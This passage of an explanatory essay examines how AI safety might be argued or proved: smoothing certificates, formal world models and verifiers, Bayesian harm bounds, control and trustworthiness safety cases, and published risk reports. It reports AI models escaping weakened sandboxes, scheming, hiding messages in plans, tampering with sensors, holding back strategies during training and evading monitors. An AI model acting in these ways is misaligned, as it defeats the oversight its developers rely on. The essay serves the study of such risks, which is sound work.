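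The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, and the user has to estimate it from samples. Suppose 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label. The user can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The remaining chance of getting a wrong certificate is up to one in 1,000, which could mean a million wrong certificates across a billion requests.

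With the same 100,000 copies, the user can lower this chance to one in a trillion, and the radius shrinks only to about 3.5σ. Certifying larger changes is harder because it takes more noise, and too much noise hides what the network needs to recognise. The certificate also applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so it does not cover a single run of the network on the original image.

*CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to language models that pass each input to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A smoothing certificate for any model covers only changes within a radius of a particular input, and it doesn't show that the original answer was safe.

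### What the proofs leave out

All these proofs need a set S with a compact description, such as five sensor readings within stated limits or every image close to a given photograph. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that proving a property for all texts in a set is practical only if the set has such a description. Without one, a verifier that can only run the model has to try every text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A verifier that examines the weights might avoid listing them all, but it would still need bounds tight enough to be useful.

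The sentence filter is the problem in the table closest to what M would need. It is meant to recognise medical questions, or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. For each box, its makers generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The tools proved that the filter gave the right label throughout 418 of the boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

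Even a proof for one of these boxes guarantees little about language, because a new rewording might fall outside the box, and a point inside it might not correspond to any sentence. The proof also does not cover the much larger model that produced the 30 numbers.

A worst-case claim about M also needs a precise statement of what M must never output. For ACAS Xu, that statement can be a comparison between two scores. "Never suggests a catastrophic action" has no such formula, because whether an action is catastrophic depends on what happens after someone carries it out.

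A developer could use a second network as the formula. The competition already does this for its image generator, where a second network estimates how far away the car is and the tools check that estimate. If the catastrophe detector C were a network, a verifier could try to prove that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in S. But the proof, like a clean test record, would not rule out catastrophes that the detector misses.

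Paul Christiano sees some hope in C needing to run only during verification, because it could then be far slower and more careful than M. The proof would in effect give M the reliability of C. A critic objected that a guarantee for every input might require running C far more often than training did, and that this would get worse in more complex environments. Christiano replied that verification might not add much computation if the behaviour being trained was hard to learn but the property was easy to satisfy, for example because every network had a nearby network that satisfied it. Whether avoiding catastrophe is such an easy property is an open question. Christiano considered the lack of a specification a bigger obstacle than the size of the network.

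### Arguments that proof is impossible

Some writers think no amount of progress will be enough, because verifying an advanced AI is impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem, published in 1953. By this theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

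*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) makes a similar argument about harm. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the procedure could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

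Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. A developer needs only one useful program that comes with a proof, and can refuse to run anything else. The verifier can therefore return either "proved" or "don't know". If 1,000 candidate programs were safe and the verifier could prove only 50 of them, the developer would reject 950 safe programs but would not run any that broke the specification. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software too, yet engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

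The theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a network, because a network with fixed weights does a fixed amount of work for each output and so always finishes. A verifier could in principle check every case. The NP-completeness result is about how long this might take, not whether it is possible. An agent that can write notes and run its own programs is closer to what Turing had in mind. Limits on its time and memory would make the question answerable in principle, but a large agent would have too many possible states to check one by one.

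This reply depends on whether a program can be both capable enough to be worth building and simple enough to prove safe. Undecidability means that any verifier that is never wrong will fail to prove some safe programs safe, but these need not be the programs people want. *Spec2Weights* (2026) is an example of building with proof in mind. It certifies networks that a language model writes from a specification. Nobody has such a network or specification for a general assistant. If M also learned while people were using it, each update would need a new proof.

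Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he gives the example of ordering an AI to disobey, which it fails to carry out whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no system can follow every conceivable order, but a safety case only needs M to avoid certain outcomes.

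Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, but proving that a system is safe may not require such predictions. A programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to guess its next one. However, the rules of chess define a legal move exactly, so a similar proof of safety would need an equally precise definition of harm.

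Yampolskiy's point about the verifier is harder to dismiss. If people trust M because a verifier approved it, they also need a reason to trust the verifier, and then whatever checked the verifier, and so on. In practice, a complicated tool can write out its proof and a much simpler program can check each step. People can read and test a short program, but they cannot rule out every mistake in it or in the hardware. He is right that a proof cannot provide absolute certainty. A safety case doesn't need certainty if the remaining doubt is small enough, although people disagree about how small that is when extinction is at stake.

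Systems theorist Forrest Landry makes an argument about machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and it does not depend on computability. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and the chips run best in conditions too cold for humans. Landry argues that, over time, the machine parts that spread most would be those whose effects on their surroundings helped them survive and multiply. This selection would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals the first machines had. He thinks no control system could detect and correct all these effects.

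This is a prediction about evolution, not a proof of logical impossibility. It holds only if harmful variants appear and spread faster than anything corrects them. Software, at least, can be copied very reliably. If one copy in 10²⁰ contained an uncorrected error, machines making a trillion copies a year would produce about one faulty copy every 100 million years. Landry's supporters reply that selection acts on everything the machines physically do, not just on their code. That is a serious objection to a proof that covers only the code, but they have not shown that correction must fail in the physical world. Landry's argument also has little bearing on a safety case for M over a limited period while people still run the factories and power stations M depends on.

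## Proving bounds on what a system does in the world

Whether a valve setting or a purchase order causes harm depends on the pipes, suppliers and people it affects, so a proof about harm must describe them as well as M's outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems around such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

One proposal for proving such bounds has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether a proposed action, or a whole policy for choosing actions, meets the specification. The action goes ahead only if the verifier has a proof that it is safe or a low enough bound on the probability of harm. Otherwise the verifier blocks it, and a simpler backup system can take over.

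The verifier checks the proposal, not the network M that produced it, so M can be far too large for the network verification tools described earlier. The hope is that the world is easier to describe than M. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose M controls the flow into a storage tank at a chemical plant. The tank overflows at 10 metres. Every minute, M proposes an inflow u, which can add up to 0.5 metres to the level. The engineers' world model is

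next level = current level + u − d,

where d is the amount the plant draws out, between 0.1 and 0.3 metres a minute. The engineers don't know how likely each value of d is, so the proof has to hold for all of them. The gauge is accurate to within 0.1 metres. In an emergency, a backup controller closes a second valve, which takes a minute, and up to 0.5 metres can flow in before it shuts. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres.

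If the gauge reads m, the true level is at most m + 0.1. After M's action it is at most m + 0.1 + u − 0.1, or m + u. If the backup then has to take over, the level can rise by another 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 metres before the valve shuts. The verifier therefore approves M's proposal only if

m + u ≤ 9.6.

At a reading of 9.2 metres, it approves an inflow of 0.4 and refuses 0.5. If it refuses everything M proposes, the backup takes over. Every approved action leaves the tank at a level from which the backup can still prevent an overflow. As long as the assumptions are true, a check that covers only the next two minutes therefore keeps the tank safe indefinitely, even if M is trying to flood the plant.

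The table shows what could happen if the verifier approves an inflow of 0.4 at a reading of 9.2 metres and one assumption is false.

| Assumption | Part it belongs to | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge is accurate to 0.1 metres | World model | If it reads 0.3 metres too low, the tank could reach 10.2 metres |
| The plant always draws at least 0.1 metres a minute | World model | If it draws nothing, the tank could reach 10.2 metres |
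| The emergency valve shuts within a minute | World model | If it takes two minutes, the tank could reach 10.4 metres |
| M can act only by choosing u | World model | M could alter the gauge's software |
| Overflow is the only harm that matters | Specification | The tank could run dry and wreck the pumps |

The proof is correct in all of these cases. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong. Here, a monitor could compare the gauge readings with the fastest rise the model allows. If the plant stopped drawing liquid, the level would rise 0.1 metres a minute faster than this limit. But the gauge can be off by 0.1 metres at both the start and the end of the comparison, so the monitor might need five minutes to be sure the model is wrong.

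The engineers could also bound the probability that the model is wrong at each step. If that bound is ε, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million per minute, this guarantees only a 59% chance of getting through a year without an overflow. The real chance may be much better, since many errors in the model would not cause an overflow. But guaranteeing a 99.9% chance would require ε to be below about two in a billion. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years of error-free records to establish that from observation alone. Because of the proof, the engineers don't need to test M for that long, but they still need strong evidence about the plant.

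### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest levels | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator learned from data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
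| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or ad hoc tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search can stop after a finite time with a measure of how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model. The tank has a level 10 proof, but its specification is only at level 3 because it covers one simple property.

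A high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. If the engineers replaced their equation with a black-box simulator, they might still get a perfect proof, but the proof would be about a simulator that nobody understood.

Specifications also become harder to write as a system becomes more general. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the world, and any simpler measure of harm would be subject to Goodhart's law. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reward for pushing further. But M may have other reasons to approach the limit. If M earns more by keeping the tank full, it will hold the level as close to the limit as the verifier allows, where a small error in the model matters most.

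### When nobody can write the model

Engineers can describe a tank by hand, but they may have to learn a model of a busy warehouse from data. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut that seems to offer a higher reward. The robot has never seen the forklifts there, so its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track where the model has enough data and not certify routes elsewhere.

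Another approach is to keep several theories and act cautiously when they disagree. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. If the committee uses the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true chance. But some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data.

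Suppose M proposes an action and there are three theories about its effects.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is 2.8%. Bengio and colleagues' simplest bound uses the theory with the largest product, which is B, and puts the risk at 20%, which is still far too low if C is true. They prove that the bound will eventually be correct if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, because the true theory's probability then approaches 100%. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes.

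An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any remaining theory. With α = 0.001, all three theories remain and the bound is 90%.

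Let p be the probability assigned to the true theory before any data, and let δ be the chance of error the developer will accept. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct at every step, however long the agent runs.

The proof tracks the true theory's posterior probability, which starts at p. When the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of this probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior therefore never falls below δp. Since δp is greater than α, the true theory then always stays in the set, and the highest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

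The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the candidates from the start, because otherwise p is zero. The developer also needs data that contain information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce such data to future work.

The method can handle one form of cheating, tampering with the sensors that record harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensors. With a small enough α, both are very likely to remain in the set. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

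### The price of caution

If p is one in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α has to be below one in 100,000. A theory with a probability barely above one in 100,000 could then block an action. If the developer wants δ to be one in a billion, a theory with a probability of about one in a trillion could block an action.

For a theory of the whole world, p might be much smaller. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, as with the ideal imitator described earlier, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe. Then α has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³ for δ = 1%. Some theory above that threshold would probably predict disaster from almost anything M did.

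Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple gambling game. An agent chose among ten slot machines whose average payouts depended on a hidden code of ten binary digits. The agent began by treating all 1,024 codes as equally likely and learned from each payout. A machine exploded and ended the game if it paid out more than a set amount, so seeking high payouts made an explosion more likely. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

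When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the average prediction of all the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the hidden code allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 10% per turn, because taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

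With a large α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often overall than the theorem guaranteed. But they were usually too low when an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The overall rate was high because they overestimated the risk of safer actions.

A useful guardrail would need to handle far more than 1,024 theories, and Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks to approximate the calculation. They ask how to keep the agent proposing the actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the network that estimates the risk.

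### Proofs about the physical world

Advocates of guaranteed safety want different degrees of certainty. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the strongest version of the case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that anyone who wants to be sure an AGI never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. The hardware would check the proofs and come with proofs about its own physical design. The 2024 proposal, which both men co-wrote, also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computation. A bound of one in a billion would satisfy the 2024 proposal but not the 2023 requirement that an AGI never do these things.

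In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that neither version will produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but the check didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still have left about 80% of the risk.

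Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats people worry about most. To predict how a new virus would affect a person, he says, a developer would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The developer would also need detailed data about the body at the start of the simulation. "Harm" can also be hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context.

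Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model doesn't have to be precise if it errs on the safe side. The tank's model gives only a range for how much liquid the plant will draw, from 0.1 to 0.3 metres a minute. If that range always contains the true figure, the proof holds in the real plant.

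For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and showing this doesn't require simulating a human body. That is a good answer to the claim that a proof needs a complete simulation, but the check still requires reliable knowledge of how every relevant pair of proteins interacts. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection. Dickson mentions that someone could instead insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's cells.

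Omohundro's solution, proposed in a comment on Ammann's post, avoids the biology. A safety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making any others. A computer can easily check whether a sequence is on the list. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making a new one.

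Imprecise models work less well when the system deals with people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If the tank's model includes a worker who disables the emergency valve, the verifier can't rely on the valve as a backup and will reject many useful actions. If the model leaves that worker out, the proof holds only if nobody disables the valve. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a safe approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

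A plan that meets its specification might also contain a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct solution. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But most design problems have many good solutions. If the AI can choose freely among 1,024 acceptable bridges, its choice could convey ten bits. Where requiring a unique solution is impractical, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

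Ammann agrees with Dickson about some uses. She doesn't think the approach can make chatbots safe, because language is too open-ended to specify formally. She thinks it is better suited to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and hopes developers could cover a wide range of uses by building many narrow systems. Those systems still wouldn't provide a safety case for an M that answers any request.

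Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, complained in the comments that advocates discuss well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that it is needed. He called the proposal "vaporware" and wanted to see a demonstration. He also said that monitoring for errors was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. In the tank example, someone might want a monitor as well as a proof, because the monitor can detect when the plant stops behaving as the proof assumes. His objection is stronger against the word "guaranteed", which suggests more certainty than a proof based on uncertain assumptions can provide.

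### What cheap proof changes

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their proposal, experts needed a great deal of work to prove even fairly simple properties of software. AI has since greatly reduced the work a proof takes. In October 2026, Axiom announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. The original proof filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean in 24 days.

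Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, checked every logical step. They also found a problem in one published argument and used a different one. In November, Axiom followed with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

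These results largely answer the objection that formal proofs take too much work for large systems. A reader doesn't have to trust the agents that wrote the 43 million lines, because the kernel would reject an invalid step. A company that changed M's policy every week could have agents search for a new proof each time. The proof would also be hard to fake, which matters if M is looking for ways around its safeguards.

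But mathematicians already agree on what a finite simple group is, and the theorem makes no claim about the physical world. A reader has to check only that the definitions and the final statement are right. For the tank, a reader must also check the claim that the plant always draws at least 0.1 metres a minute. A proof that follows correctly from that claim, however long, doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true. Dickson wrote in 2024 that AI was likely to help with proving, but that many of the hardest problems lay in modelling and specification.

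Proofs that take little effort to produce can still help with those problems indirectly. Engineers could ask for the weakest assumption that keeps the tank safe. Here, the rule m + u ≤ 9.6 works if and only if the plant draws at least 0.1 metres a minute, so the engineers know exactly what to measure. They could also ask for a proof under each of a thousand different models, or look for strange plans that meet the specification. If M could pass every check while letting the tank run dry, such a search might reveal the missing requirement before that happened.

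Making proofs easier to produce could also make a bad specification more dangerous. When proofs were hard to produce, a developer could certify only simple plans, which people could often understand. With easier proofs, M can submit far more plans, including very strange ones. A harmful plan that meets the specification can have a valid proof, just as a good plan can.

Ammann also expects AI to help with the models, by suggesting parts of them and finding cases that people have missed. She doesn't want to automate the job completely, because an AI could build errors into the model, either by mistake or because it was scheming. People would therefore still have to understand and approve the assumptions, and agents that write models as fast as they write proofs could produce far more than people can read.

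### The ARIA programme

The main public attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it to show that AI could run important systems, such as energy networks, with mathematical safety guarantees. He also hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that verifies its outputs.

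ARIA has since changed both plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to open-source tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

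Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to the thesis, as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also works on helping people write and audit those assumptions, and on how the public should decide which risks are acceptable.

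ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some aim to contain AI agents or protect code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American military research programme gave good evidence that such proofs can help. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

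Software is also the easiest place to start, because a program's code already describes much of what it will do. The engineers still need assumptions about the hardware and about what attackers can do, but they don't have to model a chemical plant or a human body. Success would therefore be stronger evidence about secure software than about controlling physical systems. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the first round continue. Researchers on one first-round project interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

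## How actual safety cases treat exceptions

Nobody has a world model or a specification good enough for a general assistant, so a developer writing a safety case today needs other arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al.) describes four kinds, which differ in how they treat exceptions: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

### Four kinds of argument

An inability argument claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A red team, whose members play the attackers, lists ways that users or the model could cause one. The team then sets tasks that the model would have to be able to do to carry out any of the plans on the list. If the model fails the tasks even after training on them, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability. This is a worst-case claim, because even a very rare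 request can't bring out an ability that the model doesn't have. But the argument could fail if the red team's list is incomplete, or if users later build software around the model that makes it more capable.

In a control argument, developers accept that the model could cause a catastrophe if left alone, but claim that monitors and restrictions would stop it. Clymer and colleagues have the red team assume that some users and models will follow the best harmful strategy available to them, so the argument covers the worst case for the model's goals. Because monitors sometimes miss things, the conclusion is usually a probabilistic bound, and it holds only while the controls are running.

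In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't. The developer tests the model's behaviour in many circumstances and argues that it will go on behaving the same way. On its own, this supports only an average-case claim. Clymer and colleagues warn about "black swans", which are inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use, like x* in the earlier example. They suggest two ways to deal with these inputs. The developer could show that only a model faking good behaviour would cause a catastrophe, and that this model isn't faking. Or the developer could find out from the model's internals whether it represents its own actions as harmless. Both would probably require fundamental research advances.

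In a deference argument, AI advisers judge that another system is safe, and the developer argues that the advisers are at least as credible as human experts. The advisers could support any claim, even a worst-case one. But their credibility depends on a trustworthiness argument about them, so the case could still fail if they get a rare question wrong.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as models become more powerful. Developers would then lose the inability argument, which covers rare requests best, just as rare failures become more damaging. None of the 16 specific arguments the paper rates gets full marks on all three of its criteria, which are practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems.

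The complete case combines these arguments into a probabilistic bound. The paper's example of an acceptable limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during one deployment. If 20 deployments each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2%.

### A case that tolerates some errors

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out a trustworthiness argument in detail for the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company, and they concentrate on sabotage, such as faking experimental data.

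People would struggle to check such an agent's work, so the company trains it through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. Another copy, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A model that imitates human judges then judges the smallest claims, and the company rewards both copies according to the result. The company aims to set the rewards so that neither copy can earn more by being dishonest.

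The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought both copies close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first three claims establish only how often the agent is wrong, so the fourth has to deal with the exceptions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is the most harmful one the agent could make, and they choose a setting in which a few such errors would do little damage. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre. A version of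 the model trained as a checker then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

Suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, and ε is 1%. The company can expect about 10 bad actions per run. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is less than one in a billion billion. But an error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions over 100 runs, and a scheming agent could make all of them in a single run. Buhl and colleagues rely on frequent retraining to keep the error rate down within each run, and on resets to stop the agent from building up a plan across runs. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, and that copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same model.

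The first claim has a gap that nobody knows how to fill. A model might avoid trying some strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it didn't want people to know about. Training would then appear to have finished even though the debaters were not playing their best, and ε′ would mean little. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up high rewards, and they call the lack of such guarantees a major gap. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly fell, this would be some evidence that the prover had not been holding back.

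The sketch also depends on the imitation judge making no systematic mistakes, and on a form of debate in which a debater can't win with a false argument that is too complicated to refute. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the sketch's argument is not strong with current techniques.

Buhl and colleagues also say their argument "only works in low-stakes contexts". If one bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe, an agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% is almost certain to cause one. To keep the chance below one in a million per run, the error rate ε would have to be below one in a billion. The third claim fails too, because retraining after an irreversible error comes too late. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the approach by debating possible actions before the agent takes them. They also hope that early AGI systems, under careful enough conditions, could do safety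 research in a low-stakes setting. The argument could reasonably be used there, but it wouldn't cover M once M has a budget and can contact contractors.

### Anthropic's first attempt

In 2025, Anthropic published a case of this kind for Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how the company wrote it. The document, about 60 pages long, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by the model was very low. Anthropic called it a risk report rather than a safety case because the latter term suggests rigorous methods and decades of data on failures in other industries, and Bowman said that AI safety was "not there yet".

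The team had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it didn't intend any, and that Anthropic would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough. The models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malicious aims, but Anthropic could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context made the model depart from its usual character. And no leading company had all the monitoring it would need.

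The team listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe. In one, the model tampers with safety experiments; in another, it steals its own weights; in a third, it sabotages government decisions. The team collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring, then wrote a couple of pages for each pathway explaining why those claims made the risk low.

This approach doesn't require proof that the model never behaves badly. If the model misbehaves in one conversation, the report can still argue that the model would lack the access to do serious damage or that someone would notice. But the report has to assume that the nine pathways represent all the others. The team revised the list until it was reasonably confident that ruling out those nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

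Most of the work was finding out how the company operated, including who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. The team talked to hundreds of people to learn this, and discovered that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the pathways.

A separate team at Anthropic checked the report, as did METR, which had access to a longer version and could request information from across the company. Both disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. However, the work took about six months, and the report came out months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model. Bowman wanted later reports to be written much faster, and Anthropic has committed to writing one for every future model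 that advances the frontier.

### What a rate of 3.1% supports

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes a later assessment, from November 2026, in which Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In one set of tests, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

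The difference between the two Mythos models is good evidence that the newer one stays within such limits more often, at least in tests. But 3.1% is about one scenario in 32. If Mythos 5.2 met 100 similar openings and had a 3.1% chance of using each, it would have about a 96% chance of using at least one.

The figure could be one factor in an estimate of how often the model causes harm, but it isn't such an estimate itself, because using a stray password in a test isn't a catastrophe and real sandboxes should have fewer openings than a deliberately weakened one. Suppose one real task in 10,000 offers an opening, the model uses 3.1% of them, and a monitor misses 1% of those attempts. The model would then leave the sandbox unnoticed in about three tasks in 100 million, or about once every three days at ten million tasks a day. The developer would need separate evidence for the other two factors,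 and would still have to say how much harm each escape might do.

The average also doesn't show how the failures are spread. The model might have a 3.1% chance of misbehaving in every scenario, or it might always misbehave in 31 scenarios out of 1,000 and never in the rest. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled those 31 scenarios would see the misbehaviour every time, and anyone looking for it could learn to trigger it. Running each scenario many times would show which description was closer to the truth.

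Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, so the rate in real use could be higher than 3.1% even if the scenarios were the same.

OpenAI and Apollo Research similarly reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat the remaining scheming as residual risk. In safety engineering, a named "risk owner" must document the measures taken and then either accept that risk or spend more to reduce it. A rate such as 3.1% can inform that decision, but the risk owner still has to explain why the remaining failures are tolerable.

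### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before release. It says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has seen before.

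卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the guidelines in more detail. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to respond to. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI said it was still putting these practices in place.

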